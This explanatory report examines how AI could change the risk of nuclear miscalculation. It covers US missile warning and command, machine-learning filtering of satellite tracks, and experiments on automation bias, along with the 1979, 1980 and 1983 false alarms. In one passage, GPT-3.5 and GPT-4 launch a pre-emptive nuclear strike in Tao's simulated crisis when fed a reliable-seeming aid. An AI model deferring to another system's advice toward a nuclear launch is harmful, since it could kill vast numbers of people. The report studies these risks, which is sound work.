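# Automation bias, decision opacity and cyber vulnerability: how AI could change the risk of nuclear miscalculation

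## How do nuclear warning and command work, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. The United States is now bringing artificial intelligence into some of the systems that feed into NC3, and other nuclear-armed states may be doing the same. This could make nuclear miscalculation more or less likely, meaning that leaders order a nuclear strike, or take a dangerous step towards one, based on a false picture of what the other side is doing.

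AI's effect on the risk of nuclear miscalculation depends on where in the process a machine's output reaches a person, how long that person has to question it, and whether anyone can still stop a mistake afterwards. Most public information on these points concerns the United States, so this section uses the American system as its example.

### From detection to launch

The United States watches for missile launches with the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose sensors can detect the heat of a missile's exhaust for as long as its engines burn. In *On the Precipice*, a study of US NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects these satellites to give the first sign of a ballistic missile attack. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had done the same work since 1970, as Albon (2026)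 reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

Sunlight reflecting off clouds can look like the heat of a missile plume to an infrared sensor, as it did to a Soviet warning satellite in 1983. The United States therefore asks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, based on different physics, before it treats a warning as real. That second sensor is radar, which measures the echo from a solid object, so whatever caused a false infrared reading is unlikely to cause a false radar reading too. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and others in Massachusetts and California face the oceans, from which submarines might fire. But a radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so confirmation comes later than the first warning. The Defense Department issued guidance on using two independent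 sources after false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had put nuclear forces on heightened alert.

Watch officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judge whether the data amount to an attack, but they have no nuclear weapons to fire. The United States has long separated the people who assess an attack from those who would carry out the response (today, US Strategic Command), which makes it harder for an alarm to lead automatically to a launch. If the warning holds up, the military convenes a series of conferences over secure lines. The first weighs the warning data, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and an execution conference oversees the sending of orders. The participants, who include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, follow a script.

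Only the president can authorise nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He chooses among options that planners have prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and transmits it over several paths at once, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. The crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. The president can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

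All of these steps have to fit into the warning time, which Hays puts at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. He does not divide that time among the steps, so the figures in this example are made up. If detection, confirmation and conferences take eight minutes, and transmitting the order and launching the missiles take five, a leader with 30 minutes of warning has 17 minutes to decide. With 15 minutes of warning, the leader has two. Halving the warning removes almost nine tenths of the decision time because the other steps take as long as before. Software that cut three minutes from the assessment would raise the two minutes to five. Much of the appeal of AI in warning comes from this potential gain, but the leader gains time only if the saved minutes are not taken up by a later step or cut short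 by an impatient adviser.

### Why the minutes matter

The time available to decide matters mainly because of launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. Missiles in silos cannot move, and a president who waits for the first explosions may lose many of them. Hays describes three options: fire on confirmed warning, fire after the first detonations, or ride out the attack and then decide. American plans contain elements of all three, and Washington deliberately keeps its rivals uncertain about which it would follow. Only firing on warning allows a false alarm to lead to a nuclear strike.

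A state does not have to rush a launch decision if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines usually provide this capability because an enemy has to find them before it can destroy them. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" telling the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communication with home is lost, a procedure that makes sense only if the decision can come after the attack. Strategists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. This stability depends on what governments believe as well as on the weapons they have. A government that suspects its submarines can now be found may feel pressure to strike first even if it is wrong.

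Miscalculation can also begin without a false report of missiles in the air. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's actions intensify a conflict without that side expecting or intending it. Hays describes a hypothetical crisis in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles, satellites register heat that could mean launch preparations, and radars record unusual returns over the Arctic. Nobody has fired anything, but the United States goes to a higher state of alert, which tightens procedures and readies forces, and Moscow can observe some of that. A warning system that misclassifies a defensive precaution can therefore do harm long before a president considers a nuclear launch.

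### Three kinds of automation

People use "AI" for techniques that fail in very different ways, which explains much of the disagreement about whether AI is already in NC3.

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind. An engineer specifies in advance what counts as a missile, for example a heat source above a certain brightness moving in a certain way, and the computer applies the rule. The SAGE air-defence network used computers to process radar data in the 1950s. The ballistic missile radars that the United States completed in 1967 filtered cluttered returns automatically, and the satellites of the 1970s picked out missile plumes by their infrared signatures. When such a system is wrong, an engineer can read the rule and find out why.

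In machine learning, engineers supply recorded examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's outputs fit the examples. The software can find patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but it can also make mistakes on cases unlike its examples. Large language models are machine-learning systems that learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text such as summaries, answers and recommendations. They would be more likely to influence a nuclear decision through an intelligence report or a briefing than through a radar.

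The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 participants from nuclear and AI policy, uses the word "AI" for all of these. By that definition, AI is already in NC3, because the United States uses rule-based software to fuse data for early warning. It is also probably exploring machine learning and may be considering generative models. Three months later John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, appeared to contradict this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), writing that he saw "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for nuclear command. The two accounts mostly agree if he meant only machine learning, but not completely, because by then a company had already announced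 machine-learning software for the warning satellites.

### AI along the chain

That software deals with the first step. SBIRS sensors pick up many things that are not missiles, and more sensitive sensors pick up more of them. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. These are raw tracks that an operator must dismiss, far short of an alert that would wake a president. The defence company Northrop Grumman trained the software on real-world data to recognise false tracks by characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. If it removes 80 per cent of them, about 240 remain for each real launch.

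The opposite error, in which the software mistakes a real missile for clutter, would be worse. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the program would show a doubtful object to an operator rather than discard it, indicate that it did not look like a real missile, and let the operator decide. He also said that when other countries change their weapons, the company must add the changes to the training material. The program is therefore least reliable on new types of missile, and an operator who has seen it be right several thousand times may not give such a case the attention it needs.

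Northrop aimed to deliver the software in early 2025, for operational use in the SBIRS ground stations that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced whether that happened. Similar software may be in use, since Forrester (2024) reported that a Space Force colonel, Heather Bogstie, told an industry conference that AI was helping operators understand missile-warning data, though she did not name a program. Because SBIRS is formally certified for nuclear command, learning software in its ground stations would be AI inside NC3 on any ordinary reading.

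At the next step, where satellite and radar data come together, the Space Force is replacing the ground system with FORGE, which now processes SBIRS data and will later take in data from the early-warning radars. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the service's own account, FORGE is due to support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock missile watch by early 2027. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* reports that a further part of the system was accepted into operations in September 2025. Sodders describes no AI in FORGE, but its modular design lets the service keep adding software, and infrared and radar data will go through the same processing. The two sensors will still work on different physics, but whether their reports stay independent will depend on what the shared software does to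 them.

A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the system is meant to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports, and to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. It would also send "confidence-scored alerts", some to analysts for a decision, some to people who only supervise, and some directly to automated processes.

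Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, discusses the project as part of the modernisation of nuclear early warning. The request, as Peck reports it, concerns missile defence and does not mention NC3, but the two are closely linked because the upgraded early-warning radars serve both. Missile defence also needs to be fast, because an interceptor launched late misses. Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. An interceptor fired at a false target costs money. The consequences of an error are far more serious if the same alert, with the same confidence score, appears in a nuclear threat conference, so a threshold that suits missile defence may be quite wrong there.

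Hays raises a related problem with the new warning satellites, which are cheaper and more numerous than SBIRS but often lack nuclear certification. Certification is a formal process for establishing that a system does exactly what its designers intend, even under attack. An indication from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. No one has publicly settled how much weight to give a fused picture when some of its data comes from uncertified sensors and a learned model does some of the fusing. The directives that govern certification are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military has settled this privately.

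People still judge whether an attack is under way. Agahi describes existing warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that machines detect and track while operators interpret the results. She distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat, which takes knowledge of the political and military situation that software may lack.

The public record on AI in the conference and the decision consists almost entirely of proposals. Strategic Command has begun to explore AI that would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", as its commander, General Anthony Cotton, put it in 2025. Hays suggests a kind of war game, running in near real time, that would simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that advisers had missed. He also finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points. The workshop participants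 put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses, partly because there is too little data. A model that sorts missile tracks can learn from thousands of examples a month, but there is no record of nuclear crises from which a model could learn how they end. The participants also knew of no US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, so the government has some time to write guidance and metrics.

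Other proposals would use AI in communications, where it might detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages around the damage faster than any operator could. Hays rates this as a medium risk because a network that rearranges itself could cut off a key decision-maker without anyone having chosen to do so. AI might also help to authenticate orders. It could also predict when equipment needs maintenance, a use that nearly everyone regards as harmless. There is no public report that the United States lets AI authorise or carry out a launch, and US officials have pledged to keep a human in the loop. Details of the electronic locks on modern warheads are secret.

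### Other nuclear-armed states

The evidence is much thinner outside the United States. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, but it is not publicly known whether any machine learning supports Russian warning or command today. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising nuclear launches, which leaves open whether China uses AI in the earlier steps. Hays expects Russia and China to integrate increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3. The workshop's specialists on China likewise discussed its potential use there.

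Even less is known about Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The gap matters for India and Pakistan because missiles between neighbours allow the shortest warning, which creates the strongest temptation to automate. Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. She may well be right, but she names no country or system, so her claim isn't evidence about any particular state.

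### AI outside NC3

The largest military use of AI by far is outside nuclear command. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, has become the Pentagon's general tool for analysing data. It has more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster.

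AI that has no direct connection to nuclear weapons can still shape a nuclear crisis. For example, image-recognition software might label a column of lorries as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst puts the finding in a report, and a language model condenses the report for a morning briefing. The president then hears that the enemy is dispersing its nuclear forces, but not that the claim came from image-recognition software or how uncertain it was. Shanahan regards such indirect paths as the less understood danger, because leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they are hearing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

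AI in conventional military systems can also threaten a rival's nuclear forces. If software could reliably find submerged submarines or mobile launchers from scattered sensor data, it would weaken the second-strike capability that allows the rival to wait rather than launch first. Shanahan counts this among the most destabilising prospects. Nuclear and conventional systems also share hardware, which strategists call entanglement. The satellites that would carry American nuclear orders, for example, mostly carry conventional traffic. A rule that kept AI out of NC3 would not cover any of these cases.

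AI brings three problems, whether it is used inside NC3 or alongside it. People may rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is known as automation bias. Users, commanders and rivals may be unable to tell how the machine reached that output or how much weight it carries, a problem called decision opacity. An adversary may also corrupt the machine by tampering with its training data, feeding it false signals or breaking into the networks that connect it to the people who depend on it.

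## What is automation bias, and how large is it in experiments?

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Aviation researchers first described it, and later studies found it in medicine and other fields where software advises people. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they accept the machine's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves.

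The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when a missile-warning officer overlooks a real launch because the software classified it as clutter. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert, as when the officer reports an attack because the software displays one, even though the radar screen is empty. Commission errors could more obviously lead to a mistaken launch, but omission errors can contribute too, for example if an officer believes a false attack report because no fault light came on.

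The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. According to the trade publication Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject find it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. An officer with this aversion might dismiss a true warning, or the software's correct finding that an alarm is false.

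Both definitions compare a person's reliance on a machine with the machine's accuracy, so a researcher has to know both before calling anything a bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, describe a common measure of reliance called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, the software puts it at 70, and the analyst then settles on 40. The analyst has moved 30 of the 60 points towards the software's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates a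 weight of 0.54. A weight near 0.5 is roughly right if the advice is independent and as good as the person's own judgement, but too low if the advice is much better.

### Why people over-rely on machines

Accepting an answer takes less effort than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias, along with the belief that the machine's judgement is superior. The difficulty of checking also seems to matter. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found the bias even when people had only one task, typically diagnosing a problem when they could not easily verify the machine's answer. Specialists had thought it arose mainly when people had to monitor a machine while doing something else. Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to cognitive load,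 the amount a person has to keep in mind at once. But they found that few studies had tested for a statistically significant difference from a group without the aid, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference. If Lyell and Coiera are right, a warning picture that fuses data from many sensors could make automation bias more likely, because an officer who doubts it has to go back to the separate infrared and radar data.

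Long periods of monitoring cause a different problem. Bainbridge (1983), a cognitive psychologist, argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating most of a job leaves people with the parts that machines cannot do, while making them worse at those parts. She also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens (quoted in a later commentary, *Ironies of automation*, 2020). Software that removes four fifths of the false missile tracks gives operators more time for each of those that remain, but it also makes their shifts quieter, which may make it harder to stay attentive.

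People also lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge pointed out, yet they need those skills to diagnose the fault and do the work by hand when a machine fails. Medical Economics reports that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, have already lost skills after working with AI assistance. Operators who no longer sort missile tracks themselves may likewise lose the ability to notice when the software sorts them wrongly.

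The effect of time pressure on automation bias is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI when short of time. In earlier experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. A shorter warning time may well lead officers to defer to software, but the experiments do not establish that it will.

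People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians, describes doctors who stop looking for evidence and perhaps transfer responsibility to the software. This effect is reportedly strongest when the software rates a case as normal. In missile warning, several people see the same output in turn, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size of the bias seems to depend partly on whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

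Organisations can cause over-reliance on software even when no individual is biased. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that standard procedures might instruct soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who follows such an instruction is doing the job correctly, so tests of individual judgement would not detect the problem.

### Why a more accurate aid can make the bias worse

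Improving an automated aid does not necessarily reduce automation bias, because people who have never seen it fail have little reason to check it. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, Lyell and Coiera's review found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate aid can still lead to fewer errors overall, even if its user misses a larger share of its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, an aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its user misses 20 per cent of those mistakes, so two errors per 100 cases get through. A better aid is wrong in only one case out of 100, but its user trusts it so much that 80 per cent of its mistakes go unnoticed, so 0.8 errors per 100 cases get through. The total had to fall, because the aid's mistakes became ten times rarer while the share that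 the user missed could rise at most fivefold, from 20 per cent to 100.

Suppose a crisis brings unfamiliar weapons or tactics, and the better aid is again wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If the user, after years of seeing it succeed, still misses 80 per cent of its mistakes, eight errors per 100 cases get through, four times as many as with the original aid. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in hospitals, where a usually reliable system may make a confident but wrong prediction about a case unlike its training data, and a busy clinician may not question it. Nuclear warning software would build up its record in peacetime but be needed most in conditions it had never encountered.

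Lyell and Coiera's review compared steady with varying accuracy, so the cause of complacency may be the absence of visible failures rather than high accuracy. If so, a very accurate aid need not make users complacent if they have seen it fail.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

Most experiments on automation bias have been small, and few have used military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by checking its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape against a guide.

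Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the easier rounds something partly obscured the aircraft, and in the harder ones it completely hid one of the three features. After answering, participants received advice and could keep or change their answer.

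The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. The adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training. These three variations make eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so most often for a human analyst when the adviser had been well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even a half-trained algorithm as better than a half-trained human.

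Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from an AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated the probability of switching at 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this reading, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with real experience rely on it about as much as they should.

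The rise from novice to beginner is modest, and the fall at the expert end is based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached almost 0.9, and only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The measure is also a problem because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing between friend and enemy would give 50. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice. The 23 per cent therefore measures how open people were to advice, but not whether they were too open, not open enough or about right.

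### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also looked separately at cases where the AI's advice was wrong, which gives a much better measure of automation bias than the overall rate of switching.

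The cadets changed their answers less often and followed wrong advice less than half as often. The figures depend on which rounds one counts.

| What the rate measures | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer, in the comparison of conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
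| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows should agree more closely, but both figures in the second are roughly half those in the first. The control rounds, in which nobody could change an answer, do not explain the gap, since counting them as "no change" would lower the first row only to about 12 and 20 per cent. Kahn and colleagues give no reason for it. Because both figures are lower by a similar proportion, the second row may leave out some of the changes. In both rows, the cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public.

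The last row is closest to what most people would mean by a rate of automation bias. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. When the AI was wrong, about one cadet in 12 and almost one member of the public in five switched to its answer. These estimates adjust for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex, and leave out the harder rounds, in which participants could not have checked the advice. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets is wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because they made this error only 20 times in all.

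Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These figures are probably much too high. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, as the random assignment implies, the cadets received correct advice about 258 times, and 229 of those rounds count as aversion. The cadets are unlikely to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

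Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably helped the cadets do better than the public, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and that alone gave them less reason to change an answer.

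For example, suppose everyone believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and it contradicts their answer. For a person who is right 52 per cent of the time, the chance that the AI is right and the person wrong is 0.48 × 0.70, or 0.336. The chance of the reverse is 0.52 × 0.30, or 0.156. The AI is about twice as likely as the person to be right, so the person should switch. For someone who is right 77 per cent of the time, the chances are 0.161 and 0.231, so this person should not switch. Both people trust the AI equally and act sensibly, but only the first would count as biased if the AI turned out to be wrong.

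The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may not remove all of skill's influence. In the same model, background in AI made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. That counts somewhat against the idea that education about AI protected the cadets, although the sample may have been too small to show an effect. The public sample also differed from the cadets in that it came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people.

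The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public's responses hardly differed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, a match between confidence and accuracy. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but in this experiment the description of testing had no connection with how often the advice was right. One sentence about testing almost doubled the rate at which these future officers changed their answers, so a misleading confidence score on a missile alert might have a similar effect.

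Cadets are not serving officers, and identifying an aircraft from its outline is very different from assessing a nuclear attack. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer. It also asked people to give an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer often sees the software's classification first and so may have less of an independent opinion to defend.

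### A simulated nuclear crisis

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* reports an undergraduate thesis experiment that comes much closer to nuclear decision-making. It put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

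One group worked from the indicators alone. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessment roughly matched events all four times for one of these two groups, but for the other it failed once, giving an absurdly high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

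The launch rate was 31.4 per cent among participants whose aid had always been reliable, 8.8 per cent among those with no aid, and 9.1 per cent among those who had seen the aid fail. Seeing a single failure was enough to remove the effect, which fits the idea that people become complacent when they never see a machine go wrong. The experiment does not show whether this would work as training for real officers, because the final crisis tested only a false warning. Participants who had seen a failure might have learned to weigh the aid's advice, or they might have stopped listening to it, in which case they would also have ignored a correct warning.

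The 113 participants were split into three groups, so the percentages correspond to only about 11 launches in the first group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no lives depended on their answers. Tao also points out that no group received the same assessment from a human expert. People might have deferred to a confident general just as readily, in which case the experiment shows deference to advice in general rather than to machines.

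The effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Leaders facing nuclear war would have strong reasons to think carefully, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But real operators would have months or years of good experience with a system instead of four rounds and, unlike Tao's participants, could not read all the data behind its output.

Tao gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an aid, neither model launched in the final crisis. With an aid that had always been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result is a reason to test whether a second model checks the first model's conclusion or just repeats it.

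### Professionals working with AI

Most of the recent evidence on how skilled people use language models comes from studies of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

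Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so the kind of haste that a missile warning would impose cannot explain their errors.

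However, the trial had no group without AI, so some or all of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

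A later trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, suggests that doctors still do not check its answers carefully enough. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations with errors in half the cases. Those who also saw figures on the model's general accuracy and a rating for each answer scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

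*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 breast X-rays. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures also compare wrong advice with right advice, so they overstate the harm relative to working alone. Even so, very experienced specialists misjudged more than half of the images for which the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, although they could see the evidence. The 8.3 per cent for cadets is therefore a poor guide to how a warning officer would behave.

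One recent trial found no sign of automation bias in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different. But this comparison tested only for copying, and nobody planted errors in the assessments to see whether the doctors would catch them. The doctors might still accept an occasional serious mistake, which is the kind that matters most in nuclear warning.

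## What do past false alarms and recent military errors show?

Real false alarms and accidents come closer than any experiment can to reproducing the pressure on an officer who believes that missiles may be on their way. They also show which checks caught an error and which did not. But there are few of them, the accounts often conflict, and the older ones involved fixed-rule automation rather than machine learning.

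### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat. About ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Within about six minutes, the officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, found that none had detected a missile, and concluded that there was no attack. The screens were showing a test scenario that had got into the live computers. Most accounts say that a technician loaded the wrong tape.

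Early on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Duty officers ordered bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The numbers on the displays kept changing and differed between command posts, which suggested a fault. Three days later it happened again. Engineers traced the problem to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the lines, this equipment constantly sent messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip sometimes turned a zero into a two.

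Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that one such alarm nearly reached the president. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 220 missiles were on their way, and then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he got a third call saying the alarm was false. Accounts differ on which alarm this was.

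In both years, the sensors worked correctly and the false data entered between them and the screens. A rule that satellites and radars must agree would therefore not have helped an officer who could see only the combined display. The officers on duty could reach the sensor data by a path that bypassed the faulty equipment, which is a strong reason to preserve such a path alongside a shared system such as FORGE. The alarms are weaker evidence about how officers would behave in a crisis, because nobody had a particular reason to expect a Soviet attack on those days.

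### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and later four more. The data came from Oko, the Soviet Union's new network of warning satellites. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge whether the warning was real and inform his superiors. He decided that it was false, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later blamed sunlight on high clouds. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm or simply waited.

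Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. He did not yet fully trust Oko. The alert had passed through 30 layers of verification faster than he thought plausible. Ground radar had also detected nothing after several minutes, though this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon.

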